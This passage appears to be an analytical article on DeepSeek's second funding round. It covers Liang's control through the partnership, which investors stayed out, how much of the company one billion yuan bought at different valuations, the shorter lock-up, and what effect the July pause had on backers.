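As in the first round, the investors in the partnership have no votes in DeepSeek, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, the company that manages the partnership. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) notes that Chengce's share of the partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors joined. Liang can therefore control the partnership while having almost no money in it. IT Home cited an estimate that he still owns about 67.42% of DeepSeek, including indirect holdings.

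The state AI fund probably bought its shares directly again, rather than through the partnership, and may have received votes with them. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, but the partnership accounts for only 3,438,974 of that. At the price Tencent paid, the remaining 32,237 yuan of capital would cost 980 million yuan, exactly what the fund reportedly invested in the first round.

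### Who stayed out

No outlet has named a backer that dropped out because of the pause, but there is one possible withdrawal among the names reported in August. 财经 reported on 27 August that an investment platform owned by the city of Hefei was in talks to join, and Tencent Tech still listed it among the investors on 9 September, but it is not one of the 31 partners in the November register. The platform may have decided against investing, failed DeepSeek's checks or put its money into one of the funds.

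A state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through a structure like DeepSeek's, a source told 科创板日报. The newspaper did not name the investor, which could have been the Hefei platform. DeepSeek had already used the same kind of structure in the first round, so the objection had nothing to do with the events of July.

JD.com is the only outside investor from the first round that does not appear in the second under its own name. Nobody reported that it had asked to take part. It was missing from 财经's August list of returning shareholders, but so was NetEase, which did invest.

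The Information listed the memory chipmaker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors, but neither is in the partnership. Their money probably went through Shixi Capital, a semiconductor investment firm. Two people close to Shixi told 财经 that Zhu was in effect running its investment in DeepSeek. In August, Shixi planned to put in about 5 billion yuan, including 1.5 billion from GigaDevice, another chip company Zhu founded. In the register, Shixi's fund holds a share worth about 3.5 billion and GigaDevice holds one worth 1.5 billion in its own name. The total is unchanged, so at least these investors kept their allocation through the autumn.

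科创板日报 learned that several investors had decided to wait and see after comparing taxes and other costs with the likely return. DeepSeek turned others away. It rejected one investor that several venture firms had wanted in their funds, after seeing the name on a list. Another person, who had tried to invest through a company set up for the purpose, told 科创板日报 that DeepSeek had examined where the money came from but never explained its criteria or the refusal. He said he had hardly ever seen this in other deals.

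These investors stayed out because of structure, cost or screening, and none is reported to have mentioned the pause. Reports may still have missed investors who lost interest in July, since they would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

### What one billion yuan bought

The published valuation of 615.5 billion yuan implies a pre-money valuation of 510 billion. That is 6.25% above the pre-pause minimum of 480 billion that Bloomberg reported, and 2% above the 500 billion given in Reuters' *DeepSeek tells prospective investors of funding pause Bloomberg News reports*.

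The pre-money valuation may not have increased, because the register suggests it was 500 billion. Nobody has explained the extra 10 billion in the published figure. The register is the better guide to what investors paid, although the 500 billion estimate also depends on the reported size of their investments.

The table shows how large a stake 1 billion yuan would buy in each case.

| Case | Pre-money (billion yuan) | New money (billion yuan) | Stake for 1 billion yuan |
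|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price before the pause, 50 billion round | 480 | 50 | 0.189% |
| Same price, final size | 480 | 105.5 | 0.171% |
| Price implied by the register, final size | 500 | 105.5 | 0.165% |
| Price implied by the published valuation, final size | 510 | 105.5 | 0.162% |

The stake of a backer who waited fell from 0.189% to 0.162%, or by about a seventh. This makes waiting look worse than it was, because roughly two-thirds of the fall comes from the larger round, as the second row shows. If the register is right about the price, that proportion is about three-quarters.

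The share price depends on the pre-money valuation, not on the size of the round. DeepSeek issued more shares in the larger round, so each investor owns a smaller fraction of the company, but the company also has 55.5 billion yuan more in cash. At a pre-money valuation of 480 billion yuan, an investment of 1 billion buys 34,266 yuan of registered capital, whether the round raises 50 billion or 105.5 billion. At 500 billion it buys 32,895 yuan, which is 4% less, and at 510 billion it buys 32,250 yuan, which is 5.9% less. A higher price could therefore have cost a backer at most about 59 million yuan on an investment of 1 billion, and may well have cost nothing.

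动察Beating reported that intermediaries on social media were offering DeepSeek allocations of doubtful origin for upfront fees as high as 17%. Even if the allocation was real, a 17% fee would have cost a backer about three times as much as the largest price increase in the table.

Expectations for the listing were also high enough that a few percent seemed unimportant. An unnamed market insider told Tencent Tech that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 trillion to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the valuation at which the new investors bought in. The article gives no calculation behind this forecast, and Zhipu's shareholders have already seen similar hopes fade quickly.

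### A shorter lock-up

The lock-up for new investors was expected to fall from five years to three as DeepSeek adapted its contracts to the STAR Market's rules. A participant told 财经 that after a listing, the exchange's rules would determine when these investors could sell. No outlet has reported that the parties agreed on this, and the contracts are private.

China's securities regulator requires anyone who buys into a company in the 12 months before it applies to list to hold the shares for three years from the purchase. A five-year lock-up would have kept the new investors waiting two years longer than that. Being able to sell two years earlier was probably worth more to them than the few percent they might have saved on the price. 财经 wrote that investors in the second round were more concerned with how they would exit, while those in the first had been happy just to get a stake.

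动察Beating calculated that if DeepSeek applies at the end of 2026, second-round investors could sell from 2029 and first-round investors from 2031. But first-round investors may be able to sell well before then. According to 智东西, their lock-up lasts five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner, and in August they were negotiating amendments to match the new terms.

The delay affects the second-round date. If the three years run from the investors' entry in the register in November 2026, they end in November 2029. If DeepSeek had signed in late July and registered the investors about six weeks later, as it did in the first round, the three years would have ended in September 2029. The difference of about two months is a real drawback, but a small one for an investment lasting at least three years, and most of it comes from slow progress in the autumn rather than the pause in July.

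### What would have happened without the pause

The only effects on prospective backers that can be confidently tied to the pause are a delay of several weeks in getting a contract and an anxious wait. A backer who signed in late July would have paid about the same price. The lock-up might have started at five years, but DeepSeek was prepared to renegotiate it with first-round investors and would presumably have done the same for this backer.

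Even without the pause, the paperwork may not have been ready. Yicai reported that Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership through which nearly everyone eventually invested, was formed in August, after DeepSeek had called off the signing. This is only weak evidence of a problem, since DeepSeek had formed the first round's partnership in the same month that investors signed and might have done so again.

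Waiting also let backers learn more about the company before investing. Between July and October, DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash and, according to TMTPost, its annualised revenue rose from under $500 million to $1 billion in about three months. Investors who signed in the autumn therefore paid the July price for a company with twice the sales. However, the shares of its listed rivals had collapsed in the meantime, and DeepSeek did not lower its price to reflect this. Most of the wait came after talks had resumed, so little of this was due to the pause.

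The pause may have helped investors who were not close to signing in July. China Mobile and China Telecom, which together invested about 11 billion yuan, may have joined only after August. If DeepSeek had completed a 50 billion yuan round by then, they might have had to wait for a third round or for the listing.

The firms most likely to have lost out are those that told 财经 in early August that they had not heard about the restart. If DeepSeek had promised them a place in July and then left them out, the pause kept them from investing at all. No one has reported who they were or whether they eventually invested.
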